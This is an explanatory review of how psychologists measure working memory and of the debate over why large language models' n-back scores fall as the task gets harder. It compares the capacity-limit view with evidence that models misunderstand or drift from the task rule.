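# Behavioural tests of working-memory capacity in large language models

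## How working memory is tested in people, and how a language model reads its input

Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information for a short time and use it in a task, such as adding two prices in one's head. Psychologists measure it with short, artificial tests, such as repeating a list of digits, saying whether a letter is the same as one that appeared a moment ago, or naming the latest of several words that went with the same cue. Since 2023 researchers have given such tests to large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The models' scores often fall as the tests get harder, much as human scores do, although the program can still read every item it is supposed to remember. Researchers disagree about the reason, mainly about whether the fall comes from one internal store of limited size or from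 the way the program looks items up in its text.

### Seven items, or four

In *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016) use "capacity" descriptively, for the fact that people can keep only a limited amount of mental content available at once. The clearest sign of this is that accuracy drops as load increases. Load is how much a test asks a person to hold, such as the length of a list. A capacity limit is then the load beyond which performance falls below a stated criterion, and its value depends partly on where the experimenter sets that criterion.

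The best-known estimate of working-memory capacity comes from Miller (1956), who observed in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* that, for many kinds of material, people can repeat about seven items straight after hearing them. The number of items mattered far more than the information in them. In experiments, people could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry one bit each, and about five words, which carry about 10 bits each if drawn at random from a thousand. If memory held a constant amount of information, as Miller had first supposed, people who can repeat seven decimal digits, at about 3.3 bits each or 23 in total, should manage only two or three such words. Miller called the items chunks, meaning units that a person already knows as wholes.

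With practice, people can fit more into each chunk. Miller's colleague Sidney Smith trained himself to rename groups of binary digits (such as 101 as 5) until he could repeat about 40 binary digits in a row. The number of chunks he could hold had hardly changed, but each chunk stood for more digits. Miller ended his paper by suspecting that the repeated appearance of the number seven was "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

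Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, later argued that the real limit is lower, at three to five chunks and about four on average, and that it appears only when the experiment stops people from grouping items or silently rehearsing them. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* illustrates the two estimates with two strings of digits. One, 9 1 7 0 3 1 2, has seven unrelated items, and the other, 911 007 101 123, has twelve digits that form four familiar groups. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* reports that when Chen and Cowan blocked silent rehearsal, participants recalled only about three chunks, whatever the length of the list or the size of the chunks.

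People can hold roughly seven items when they use memory strategies, and an estimated four without them. The span also depends on the material. In the studies collected in *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, it was around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words, between four and five for colours, and one or two for shaded cubes. A capacity figure for people or anything else therefore means little unless the experimenter also states the material, the test and the criterion.

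### The tests

In the n-back test, which Kirchner introduced in 1958, a person sees one letter at a time and says whether each one matches the letter n places earlier. Here is a short run of 2-back.

| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Correct answer | Remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f | none | no match | |
| 2 | k | none | no match | |
| 3 | f | f | match | |
| 4 | p | k | no match | |
| 5 | k | f | no match | lure: k appeared three back |
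| 6 | r | p | no match | |
| 7 | r | k | no match | lure: r appeared one back |

In a lure, the current letter matches an earlier one at a nearby but wrong distance. Someone who answers "match" to the k in position 5 has evidently remembered the letter but forgotten its position. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) notes that psychologists usually explain such errors as a failure to select the target over competing items.

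The n-back test requires people to update what they remember as well as store it. At 2-back, a person has to keep two letters in order, compare the new letter with the older of the two, drop that older letter and move the others along, then repeat this a second or two later. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024), which brought the test to language models, stresses this constant updating and reports that human performance typically drops sharply at n = 3. That is lower than either classic estimate, which is unsurprising given the extra work involved.

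In the simpler digit span test, the experimenter reads out a list of digits, such as 5 2 9 4, and the person repeats it. The lists get longer until the person fails. Span usually means the length of the longest list that the person repeats in the right order on half of the trials. In the backward version, the person must hold the digits in mind and reverse them, so the correct answer to the same list is 4 9 2 5. Tests with word lists work the same way. Psychologists call these simple span tests because no other task comes between the items.

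Complex span tests put a second task there. In operation span the second task is arithmetic. A person might see:

- Is (2 × 3) + 1 = 7? Then the letter F.
- Is (8 ÷ 2) − 1 = 4? Then the letter K.
- Is (3 × 3) − 2 = 7? Then the letter R.

The person answers yes, no and yes along the way, then has to recall F, K and R in order. The sums take up time the person would otherwise spend rehearsing the letters. Daneman and Carpenter's reading span test, from 1980, has the same structure. People read sentences aloud and then recall the last word of each. If a person has a long simple span but a short complex span, limited storage alone is unlikely to explain the short complex span.

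Tests of proactive interference, in which earlier information impairs recall of later information, often pair the same cue with several words in turn. For example, an experimenter might present the pairs fruit-plum, tool-saw, fruit-pear, tool-hammer, fruit-fig and tool-axe, then ask for the latest fruit. The correct answer is "fig", and a person who says "pear" has recalled an outdated pair. Asking for the first fruit would instead test retroactive interference, in which later information impairs recall of earlier information.

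This design is useful because the experimenter can add outdated pairs without adding anything the person needs to remember. With two cues, there are only two current words, however long the list is. A fall in accuracy is therefore hard to attribute to the number of items the person must hold, unless old pairs take up room because the person fails to clear them out. People differ in how well they resist the old pairs. *Working memory capacity as a unitary attentional construct*, a conference presentation from Randall Engle's laboratory, lists the build-up of proactive interference among the effects associated with scores on complex span tests.

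### Scoring n-back with d′

An n-back block yields two rates. The hit rate is the share of true matches that the subject accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-matches that the subject wrongly accepts. The measure d′ (say "d-prime") combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1.

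Gong, Wan and Wang used blocks of 24 letters with 8 matches and 16 non-matches. If a subject catches 6 of the 8 matches and wrongly accepts 4 of the 16 non-matches, the hit rate is 0.75 and the false-alarm rate is 0.25. The corresponding z-scores are about 0.674 and −0.674, and the difference between them is about 1.35.

The formula is based on the assumption that each letter gives the subject some evidence for "match", and that the subject says "match" when the evidence passes a threshold. Evidence on true matches and evidence on non-matches each follow a bell curve with the same spread, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in units of that spread. A cautious subject sets a high threshold, which lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, while a bold subject sets a low threshold, which raises both, but d′ doesn't change.

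Accuracy, by contrast, can be high even if the subject ignores the letters. In the same block, a subject who answers "no match" every time gets 16 of 24 right, or 67%. The subject in the worked case gets 18 of 24, or 75%, which looks only slightly better. With only 2 matches among 24 letters, always answering "no match" would score 92%.

Two subjects with the same accuracy can also differ in ability. Suppose one catches 7 of the 8 matches and accepts 6 non-matches, while the other catches 2 matches and accepts 1 non-match. Both have 17 answers right, but their d′ values are about 1.47 and 0.86.

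Because z is infinite for rates of exactly 0 or 1, experimenters adjust those rates slightly inward. A single d′ also combines lures with ordinary non-matches. If the block in the worked case had 4 lures and all 4 false alarms were on them, the d′ of 1.35 would not show that the subject had failed every lure but made no other false alarms. Gong therefore reports false alarms on lures separately.

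Estimating a capacity limit from d′ requires a cut-off. Gong and colleagues chose d′ = 1 based on the overall difficulty of the task, so the capacity is the n at which d′ drops to around 1. For a subject with no bias towards either answer, d′ = 1 means about 69% hits and 31% false alarms. This cut-off is reasonable but conventional, and a stricter one would give smaller capacities from the same data.

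### Why people have a limit

Psychologists agree on the limit far more than on its cause. Popular models in the 1960s and 1970s attributed the limit to the size of one or more short-term stores. *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* describes a later shift towards explaining it by a fixed amount of general-purpose attention. Four theories matter most for the comparison with language models.

In slot theory, working memory has a fixed number of places, K, and each holds one item. Items that get a place are stored accurately, and the rest are not stored at all. With three places and six items, a person questioned about a random item would answer precisely half the time and guess the other half. Precision should therefore stay level until the places run out. *Changing concepts of working memory* (Ma, Husain and Bays, 2014) reviews experiments in which people report a remembered colour by pointing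 to it on a colour wheel, which lets researchers measure the size of each error. The errors spread out gradually as items are added, so precision does not stay level and then drop suddenly. Some theorists have since revised slot theory so that several places can hold the same item when there are few items, which makes the theory similar to its main rival.

The rival theory treats capacity as a limited resource divided among items, with no maximum number of items. Each added item leaves less of the resource for the others, so every memory becomes noisier. This fits the gradual loss of precision. It also fits a finding that Ma and colleagues emphasise: when people know that one item is more likely to be tested, they remember it more precisely and the others less so. Researchers have not settled what the resource consists of in the brain. The theory also has difficulty explaining results from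 mixed lists. People recall letters followed by digits better than an equally long list of letters alone, and there is no obvious reason for this if the supply depends only on the number of items.

Engle (2002), in *Working Memory Capacity as Executive Attention*, describes capacity as a general limit on the ability to control attention, which matters most when interference brings up a response that conflicts with the current task. He cites evidence that people with high working-memory scores also do better on tests that require almost no memory, such as the Stroop test (naming the ink colour of a word that spells another colour) and looking away from a sudden flash. Lee and Engle (2026), in *Beyond Working Memory Capacity*, support this view with statistical studies. In one, taking attention control into account lowered the correlation between working-memory capacity and reasoning ability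 from 0.63 to 0.40. This leaves much of the correlation unexplained, and the same review cites studies in which plain storage predicted reasoning. Engle has also revised some of his views. In *Working Memory and Executive Attention* (2018), he argues that working-memory tests mainly reflect maintaining information, while reasoning tests mainly reflect discarding information that is no longer useful.

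Oberauer and his co-authors favour the explanation that items in working memory interfere with each other, which doesn't require a store that runs out. They distinguish three forms of interference. Items can be confused at recall because their cues are too similar. They can be superimposed, like words printed over other words. Or one item can take over a feature it shares with another, leaving the other item without it. Experiments that tested the last two forms against each other supported only superimposition.

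A little algebra shows how overlaying works. Suppose memory ties each item, a list of numbers vᵢ, to a marker pᵢ for its place in the list, and adds all these ties together in one table of connections. Cueing the table with the marker for place 1 (with markers of length 1) returns

v₁ + (p₁·p₂) v₂ + (p₁·p₃) v₃ + …

The product p₁·p₂ measures how much the markers for places 1 and 2 overlap. If they overlap by half, a person recalling the first item gets it with half of the second mixed in. Longer lists add more terms and more distortion, but there is no maximum length. Oberauer, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2012) built a model of complex span on this principle in *Modeling working memory*. In their model, material from the second task, such as the sums in operation span, enters memory involuntarily and adds its own terms. Free time between the sums helps because the person can use it to remove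 those terms.

According to the 2016 review, interference best explains the findings as a whole, though it has difficulties of its own, and a resource explanation remains tenable. The review rejects the idea that memories simply fade within seconds, at least for verbal material. One reason is that people show the usual limit of two or three visual objects even when no time passes between seeing the objects and answering, so such limits can evidently arise without time to forget.

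### How a transformer reads

The language models in these tests are transformers, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which can be common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks or line breaks. The context window is the text that the model can read when it produces its next token. Psychological tests use little of this window. Each prompt in Gong's study held one instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence, and each sequence had 24 letters with an answer beside each letter. Such a prompt is a few hundred tokens long, while even GPT-2, a model from 2019, can read 1,024.

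Each token's position in the model has a vector, or list of numbers, called the residual stream. At first this vector encodes little more than the token itself. Each layer in turn takes the vector as input and adds to it, so the vector at a letter in an n-back sequence can come to encode the letter's position and which letters came before it.

Information moves between positions through attention. From the residual stream the layer computes three further vectors at each position: a query, a key and a value. The query works like a search term, the key like an index entry, and the value like the content filed under that entry. The layer compares the current position's query q with the key kⱼ of each position j that it can read, its own included, and turns the resulting scores into weights:

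aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √dₖ) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √dₖ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

The model multiplies the query with each key to get a score, then divides the score by the square root of dₖ (the number of entries in a key). The softmax exponentiates these scaled scores and divides each result by their sum, which gives weights that add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the output is mostly the first value. The sum leaves out later positions because a transformer of this kind uses only the current and earlier ones.

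Like the sum from Oberauer's table of connections, the result is a target mixed with some of its neighbours, but the mixing happens at a different stage. In the interference theory, the items are superimposed in storage. A transformer keeps a separate key and value for each position and mixes the values only at retrieval, so a sharper query could in principle pick out one item alone. However, earlier layers may already have mixed information from several letters into one position's vector, in which case even a query that selected only that position would retrieve a mixture.

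A layer runs several attention heads in parallel. Each head computes queries, keys and values in its own way and therefore has its own pattern of weights. For example, one head may weight the token just before the current one, while another may weight earlier occurrences of the same letter. Scores can depend on position as well as content, because the model receives information about each token's position. The n-back task requires both, since the model must compare the current letter with the one n places back. After attention, the layer processes each position's vector separately and adds the result to the residual stream.

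A forward pass is one run through all the model's layers. At the end of the pass, the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, including, in n-back, the tokens for "match" and "no match". For a longer answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and starts another pass. A single pass has only as many steps as the model has layers, so a model that writes out its reasoning gets more computation. It also puts its intermediate results into the text, where later passes can use them.

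Because no position can read later ones, the keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when the text grows, so the software caches them instead of recomputing them. In the standard design, this cache keeps an entry for every token in every layer, and the entries do not fade or change. A word that has gone out of date, like "pear" once "fig" has appeared, keeps its original key and value. The model can only compute new queries that give the old word less weight.

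Engle uses "attention" to mean a person's ability to stay on task and resist distraction, whereas in a transformer it means a weighted average. *Working Memory and Attention* (Oberauer, 2019) distinguishes theories that treat attention as a limited resource from those that treat it as selective processing. The transformer's operation is closer to selective processing, but the shared name is not evidence that people and transformers use the same mechanism.

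### The puzzle

A person doing 3-back has to remember three letters that are no longer on the screen. A transformer still has every letter's key and value in its cache, so going from 1-back to 3-back changes which earlier letter it must compare with the current one, but not how much it must store. If storage were the only limit, performance would not depend on n, but Gong and others have found that scores fall as n rises and that false alarms cluster on lures. Researchers have proposed that models have a capacity limit like the human one, or that they misunderstand the task and follow another rule. They have also proposed that a test whose items stay in the context window does not measure working memory at all, or that attention-based retrieval fails, either because attention does not single out the right item or because other items interfere with the decision afterwards.

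## The view that language models have a human-like capacity limit

The simplest answer to this puzzle is that language models, like people, can work with only a few items at a time, however much text they can read. Gong and colleagues proposed this in a 2023 preprint and published it in 2024 at AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference. They defined a model's working memory as an emergent ability, meaning one that nobody designed, to keep and manipulate selected information during a task. They predicted that this ability would be limited, as it is in people.

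### The n-back experiments of 2023 and 2024

Gong and colleagues mainly tested gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that ran ChatGPT at the time. They told it to answer "m" for a match and "-" otherwise. They sent the letters one at a time as chat messages, and the model answered each one before it received the next. They ran 50 blocks of 24 letters at 1-back, 2-back and 3-back, with 8 matches in each block. They drew the letters from the 20 consonants other than m.

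The researchers set the temperature to 1, so the software draws each answer at random according to the model's probabilities. This adds errors unrelated to memory. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.7 on every trial. It scores 100% if the software always picks the most likely answer, but only about 70% if the software draws at random.

The letter test had three variants. In one, each letter came with three to six random symbols, such as # and %, which the model had to ignore. In another, each new letter came with a note on whether the previous answer was right. In the third, the model wrote out its reasoning after each answer, too late to help with that answer, but the reasoning named the letters concerned and so could help with later ones.

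Gong and colleagues also replaced the letters with small grids made of text characters. An X appeared in one of nine cells, and the model had to say whether it had appeared in the same cell n grids earlier. They repeated this with noise symbols and with grids of up to 7 × 7 cells. The table shows, for the main versions, whether d′ changed significantly with n and where it was significantly above their cut-off of 1.

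| Version (gpt-3.5-turbo) | Did d′ change with n? | n at which d′ was above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | yes | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Letters, with written reasoning | yes | 1 and 2 |
| Letters, with feedback | yes | 1 |
| Letters, with noise symbols | no | none |
| 3 × 3 grid | yes | 1 |
| 7 × 7 grid | yes | 1 and 2 |
| 3 × 3 grid, with noise symbols | no | none |

In the plain letter version, d′ fell steeply and was only just above 1 at 3-back (p = 0.048, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Gong and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT has a capacity of about 3, which is also where human scores typically drop.

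They compared the effect of the noise symbols to distraction in people. However, the symbols lowered scores so far that d′ was not reliably above 1 even at 1-back, where the model only has to compare each letter with the one before it. The symbols probably made the letters hard to pick out in the first place. For example, the tokenizer may have joined some letters to the symbols beside them.

Larger grids raised the scores. Gong and colleagues suggest that positions interfere less with each other when there are more of them. This is plausible, since a randomly placed X lands in any particular earlier cell one time in nine on the smallest grid and one time in 49 on the largest. A fixed limit on the number of items stored explains the improvement less well, because at 2-back the model has to remember two positions whatever the size of the grid.

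Seven other models took the plain letter version, with 30 blocks at each n. GPT-4 did far better than the rest. Its scores also fell as n rose, but its d′ was above 1 in all 30 blocks even at 3-back. Gong and colleagues did not test it above 3-back because of the cost, so they could not say where its limit was. The other six were open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters. Their d′ was not reliably above 1 at any n and did not change reliably with n.

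Zhang, Jian and colleagues (2024), in *Working Memory Identifies Reasoning Limits in Language Models*, linked n-back scores to reasoning. They found that larger models still had serious difficulty, especially with complex versions of the task, and that some prompting strategies helped more than others. In their view, models still need prompts corrected by hand to find good ways of solving a problem, and need better planning and search. However, *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) points out that Zhang and colleagues showed all the items at once, which makes different demands on working memory. A person who could see the whole list would only need to look back along it.

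Newer models have replaced the ones in these experiments, but their scores also fall as n rises. In October 2026 Gong reported this drop in 15 models from three families, with errors concentrated on lures. The largest of these models has 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the biggest models of 2026 would score.

### From a similar curve to a similar limit

Gong and colleagues did not set out their argument in steps, but it runs roughly as follows:

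1. In people, n-back measures working-memory capacity.
2. Models' scores fall as n rises, in the same way as human scores.
3. Two systems whose scores fall in the same way probably have similar limits.

It would follow that language models probably have a capacity limit like the human one. Gong and colleagues wrote that the pattern might reflect a fundamental constraint of the model's architecture, and that the model's low-level mechanisms might resemble human ones "at least in some aspects". In a follow-up, *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, Gong and Zhang looked for the constraint in the attention operation.

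Several findings support this argument. The fall in GPT-3.5's scores was large, and neither feedback nor written reasoning removed it. Some human data also fit a limit of 3. Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007), in *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, gave 3-back to students, who caught 68% of ordinary matches and wrongly accepted 25% of ordinary non-matches. Those averages give a d′ of about 1.1, so a cut-off of 1 puts the students' limit at about 3 too. The errors on lures are a more specific similarity to humans than the fall in scores, because a system could get worse under load without confusing nearby positions in particular.

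But human scores at 3-back vary widely. Schmiedek, Lövdén and Lindenberger (2014), in *A task is a task is a task*, tested younger adults with digits, one every four seconds, who got 89% right. If they did equally well on matches and non-matches, their d′ was about 2.5, which would put their limit well above 3. Burgoyne, Frank and Macnamara (2024), in *Which “working memory” are we talking about?*, used letters, one every 2.75 seconds, with many lures, and their participants got only 61% right. The studies differed in participants as well as procedure, so pace may not be the main reason for the gap. Still, people do not have a fixed n-back limit that a model could match, and pace has no equivalent in a model that loses no information between letters.

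GPT-3.5's limit also varied with the format. By the same rule, it was 3 with letters, about 2 with the small grid or with feedback on letters, and at most 1 with noise symbols. Feedback is commonly used to improve human scores, but it did not help GPT-3.5.

The evidence that the curves have the same shape is weak. Gong and colleagues didn't test any people, but plotted human accuracy from one earlier experiment for comparison. Each curve has only three points, so almost any steady fall would look similar. Only two of the eight models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, showed such a fall.

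Even a perfect match between the curves would not establish a similar limit. Imagine a subject that remembers every letter but finds the right one by stepping back one place at a time, with a 55% chance of getting each step right. It reaches the correct letter with probability 0.55ⁿ. When it goes wrong, it compares the current letter with an unrelated one, which is the same by chance one time in 20. Its scores would be:

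| n | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 2% | 2.2 |
| 2 | 34% | 3% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 21% | 4% | 0.9 |

Under the d′ = 1 rule, this subject has a working-memory capacity of about 3, although its storage is unlimited. The example shows only that the rule cannot distinguish a full store from unreliable retrieval, and no one has proposed that GPT-3.5 works this way. A model that drifts to an easier task, such as 1-back, would also do worse at 2-back and 3-back, and the instruction was not very clear. At 2-back, it described a match as a letter that is "the same as the previous two letter(s) ago".

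### Whether n-back measures capacity in people

Gong and colleagues call n-back "arguably the gold-standard measure of working memory capacity", citing a 2002 review by Kane and Engle. In 2007, Kane and colleagues wrote that n-back had received little validation, and they compared it with operation span in 129 students. If both tests mainly measure capacity, people who do well on one should do well on the other. At 2-back, none of the students' scores correlated reliably with operation span. At 3-back, the highest correlation was 0.22, which means the two scores shared about 5% of their variance. The 3-back scores correlated more strongly, at up to 0.42, with Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns.

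Redick and Lindsey (2013), in *Complex span and n-back measures of working memory*, found much the same when they pooled 20 samples. The average correlation between n-back and complex span was 0.20, and only 0.14 when both tests used verbal material, as the main test of ChatGPT did. Simple span correlated with n-back at least as strongly, at 0.25 on average, so adding a second task to a span test does not seem to strengthen its correlation with n-back.

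Schmiedek and colleagues object that a low correlation between two single tests does not show that they measure different things, because each test also depends on its own skills, such as counting quickly, which lower the correlation. They gave nine working-memory tests to 204 adults and used a statistical model to separate what tests of the same kind share from what is specific to each test. Their paper, *A task is a task is a task*, concludes that n-back and complex span are both valid indicators of a common ability, which accounted for 71% of the variance in reasoning among the younger adults. According to *Designing and evaluating tasks to measure individual differences in experimental psychology*, the correlation between n-back and complex span rose to 0.69 in this analysis.

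Burgoyne and colleagues used a similar method with 1,272 people and found a correlation of 0.45 between n-back and complex span, or about 20% shared variance. They had only two n-back tests, which were more reliable than their span tests. When they partly reduced this imbalance by adding other memory tests to each set, the correlation rose to 0.57, which is still only about a third of the variance. They suggest that complex span mostly requires people to hold on to items despite distraction, while n-back mostly requires them to let go of items that no longer matter. Someone who fails to let go of old letters at 3-back may accept a letter from five or six places back. If they are right, n-back scores may reflect the ability to discard old letters more than the number of letters a person can hold.

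Even on Schmiedek's more favourable estimate, a single n-back test predicts a person's span poorly. In the same data, one n-back test and reading span correlated at 0.09 among younger adults, and correcting for measurement error raised this only to 0.11. Versions of n-back that require recall may predict span better. Kane and colleagues cite a study in which people recalled the word n places back instead of judging whether it matched the current one, and scores correlated with operation span at about 0.50. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* also finds that a recall version measures capacity well. But the tests of ChatGPT used the ordinary version, with yes-or-no judgements.

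These low correlations concern differences between people, so they do not prove that Gong and colleagues are wrong about why scores fall as n rises. Each extra letter could take up capacity in everyone, even if the people who score highest do so because they are better at discarding old letters. But the correlations do make it unsafe to treat the n at which a person or a model starts to fail as the number of items it can hold.

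### Scores and general ability

A defender of the view can reply that n-back need not resemble span tests, because it tracks general ability in models as it does in people. In Burgoyne's study, n-back correlated with fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about new problems) at 0.74, compared with 0.66 for complex span. GPT-4 scored highest on n-back, followed by GPT-3.5 and then the open models, and this ranking matched their general reputations at the time. Gong and colleagues therefore proposed that n-back scores might reflect the general intelligence of language models.

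This ranking has only three levels, because six of the eight models are nearly indistinguishable. The larger problem is that almost any test of language models tracks general ability. Researchers measure this with factor analysis, which estimates how far scores on different tests rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) reports that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people, though similarity among the tests may have inflated the figure. The general factor's share was 75% across ten benchmarks and 156 models in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and 90% across five benchmarks and 19 models in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026). Those five benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science,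 and none tests working memory. A new test would probably correlate with them whatever it measured.

Model size is one likely reason why n-back scores correlate with instruction following and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that, across 29 models, the largest factor, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. Larger models may be better at all three tasks without any limited memory store connecting them.

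Better evidence would be a correlation between scores on n-back and other memory tests that remains after controlling for general ability, though even that would not show that the tests depend on a single resource. Gong and colleagues did not test for such a correlation, but they recommended that later studies also give models span tests.

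## The view that low scores show a misunderstood task

A person who scores badly at 2-back may have a poor memory, or may think the task is to compare each letter with the one before it. Experimenters guard against this with instructions, worked examples and practice runs, and a confused person can ask. Gong and colleagues had attributed GPT-3.5's low scores at 2-back and 3-back to a capacity limit of about 3. Because language models are less inclined than people to express uncertainty, Xiaoyang Hu and Richard Lewis suspected that the model had misunderstood the rule. In their July 2025 conference paper, *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, they conclude that this is at least part of the explanation.

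### Answers that name the letter

Hu and Lewis reused Gong's test sequences but changed the form of the answer. The model had to write a sentence such as "h and z are different" instead of "m" or "-", with the second letter being the one it identified as n places back. Before each test sequence, the model saw another 24 letters with all the correct answers.

Because the model names a letter, researchers can also score its answers against rules it was not told to follow. Hu and Lewis call these m-back rules, where m differs from the instructed n. The table shows a subject who was told to do 2-back but does 1-back.

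| Position | Letter | Letter two back | Letter the subject names | Correct verdict | Subject's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | none | none | different | different |
| 2 | z | none | t | different | different |
| 3 | t | t | z | identical | different |
| 4 | h | z | t | different | different |
| 5 | h | t | h | different | identical |
| 6 | s | h | h | different | different |
| 7 | v | h | s | different | different |
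| 8 | s | s | v | identical | different |

The named letters show that the subject followed 1-back perfectly and named the correct letter for 2-back only at positions 1 and 6, where the two rules agree. The verdicts alone, with 5 out of 8 right, two missed matches and a false alarm on a lure, would look like a weak memory that confuses nearby positions. Errors on lures are therefore weaker evidence of human-like memory than they seem, because anyone doing 1-back accepts every lure one place back.

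The new format also makes the task easier, because both letters are next to each other in the text by the time the model writes "identical" or "different". Models almost always gave the right verdict once they had named the right letter, so Hu and Lewis focus on retrieval accuracy, the share of answers that name the correct letter.

### Three levels of performance

All eight models had perfect retrieval accuracy at 1-back. At 2-back and 3-back they fell into three groups.

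| Group | Model | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | 8% |
| Low | Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 17% |
| Low | Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 20% |
| Low | Qwen 1.5 32B | 14% | 22% |
| Middle | Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
| Middle | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 43% |
| High | Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 84% |
| High | Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

The low group's scores fall sharply between 1-back and 2-back, then stay roughly level, with three of its four models doing slightly better at 3-back than at 2-back. If the models were running out of working-memory capacity, their scores should fall further at 3-back, whereas a model that does 1-back whatever the instruction should do about equally badly at 2-back and 3-back.

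Qwen 1.5 14B's scores are almost exactly what the 1-back rule would produce. A model that always named the previous letter would correctly answer "none" for the first letter of each sequence and get the second wrong. After that, the previous letter would match the letter two back about one time in 20. Such a model would score about 9% at 2-back and slightly less at 3-back.

Hu and Lewis tested comprehension more directly by writing out three complete sets of answers to each sequence, one each for 1-back, 2-back and 3-back. They then measured the probability that one model from each group assigned to the named letters in each set, both with and without the solved sequence.

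When instructed to do the 2-back task, Qwen 1.5 14B gave the highest probability to the 1-back answers, even after a solved 2-back sequence, so it evidently had not learned the rule. Gemma 2 27B also favoured the 1-back answers when given only the instruction, but favoured the 2-back answers when the solved sequence was added. Llama 3.1 70B favoured the 2-back answers from the instruction alone. The results for 3-back were similar.

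Practice with feedback did not help Qwen either. Hu and Lewis gave it sequences of four letters, corrected each attempt and explained the right answers, as an experimenter might with a person. It never got two in a row right. In the 2-back transcript, Qwen responded to the second letter of every practice sequence by naming the first, as it would in 1-back, although the instructions told it to write "none" there. Only one letter had come before that point, so a full memory cannot explain the mistake. Qwen did not always follow 1-back, though. When the fourth letter repeated the second, it correctly named the second, perhaps because it was copying the pattern of the first worked example.

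For the other two models, this short practice replaced the long solved sequence. Gemma's retrieval accuracy rose by 4 points to 61% at 2-back but fell by 5 points to 31% at 3-back. Llama stayed at 99% at 2-back but dropped from 93% to 62% at 3-back. A procedure closer to human practice is therefore not necessarily better for a model.

### Drifting to an easier rule

Gemma's errors developed differently from Qwen's. At 2-back, it began by naming the letter two back, but about halfway through the sequence it started naming the previous letter more often than the correct one. At 3-back, it named the letter two back more often than the correct one after only a few letters. Hu and Lewis describe GPT-3.5 in the same way, though the letter-by-letter results they present for the middle group are Gemma's. They call this pattern a failure to maintain the task set, the rule a subject is currently following.

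They suspected that Gemma's early mistakes caused later ones. To test this, they replaced its first answers in the sequence with 1-back answers and let it answer the rest. The more 1-back answers they inserted, the more Gemma went on to give, despite the 2-back or 3-back instruction and the solved sequence. Inserting correct answers did not increase later correct answers as much. Gemma was therefore doing more than copying the preceding pattern, since the easier rule influenced it more.

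Models make similar mistakes on tasks unrelated to n-back. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, so they had understood the task. The researchers then rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more wrong answers they put in, the less accurate the models were on turn 100.

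With an error-free history, models of more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect up to turn 100, but they too got worse when the history contained errors. The one exception Sinha and colleagues found was Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before each answer. These models were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

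It is unclear how far this remedy extends. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. The new errors resembled the old ones in structure, and the effect persisted even when models received outside feedback or successfully checked the attempts themselves.

A defender of the capacity view could reply that losing the rule is itself a failure of working memory. On Engle's account, capacity is largely control of attention, and the easier rule could compete for that attention. This reply is somewhat plausible for Gemma and GPT-3.5, which began with the right rule. It doesn't support the claim that GPT-3.5 can hold about three letters, because a model can drift to 1-back while every letter is still available. It also explains little about the low group, whose members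 didn't have the correct rule to begin with.

### Practice, recitation and longer distances

Hu and Lewis tested the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, on tasks up to 10-back. They also tried curriculum learning, in which the model practises on easier versions first. Before a 4-back test, for example, Llama saw solved sequences for 1-back, 2-back, 3-back and 4-back.

| n | Right letter | Right letter, after easier versions | Right verdict | Right verdict, after easier versions |
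|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 75% | 80% | 83% | 90% |
| 9 | 66% | 80% | 78% | 90% |
| 10 | 57% | 72% | 72% | 85% |

These results are strong for distances at which most people would struggle. But without the extra practice, Llama's 72% accuracy at 10-back is only slightly above the 67% that a model would get by always answering "different".

Easy cases also seem to inflate the retrieval figures. At 10-back, the correct answer for the first ten letters of every sequence is "none", because there is no letter ten places back. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,200, the total for 50 sequences of 24 letters, so they apparently include these easy cases. If Llama got all of those right, it named the correct letter on about 26% of the remaining trials, or 51% after practice on easier versions. Even 26% is far above the 5% expected from picking one of 20 letters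 at random.

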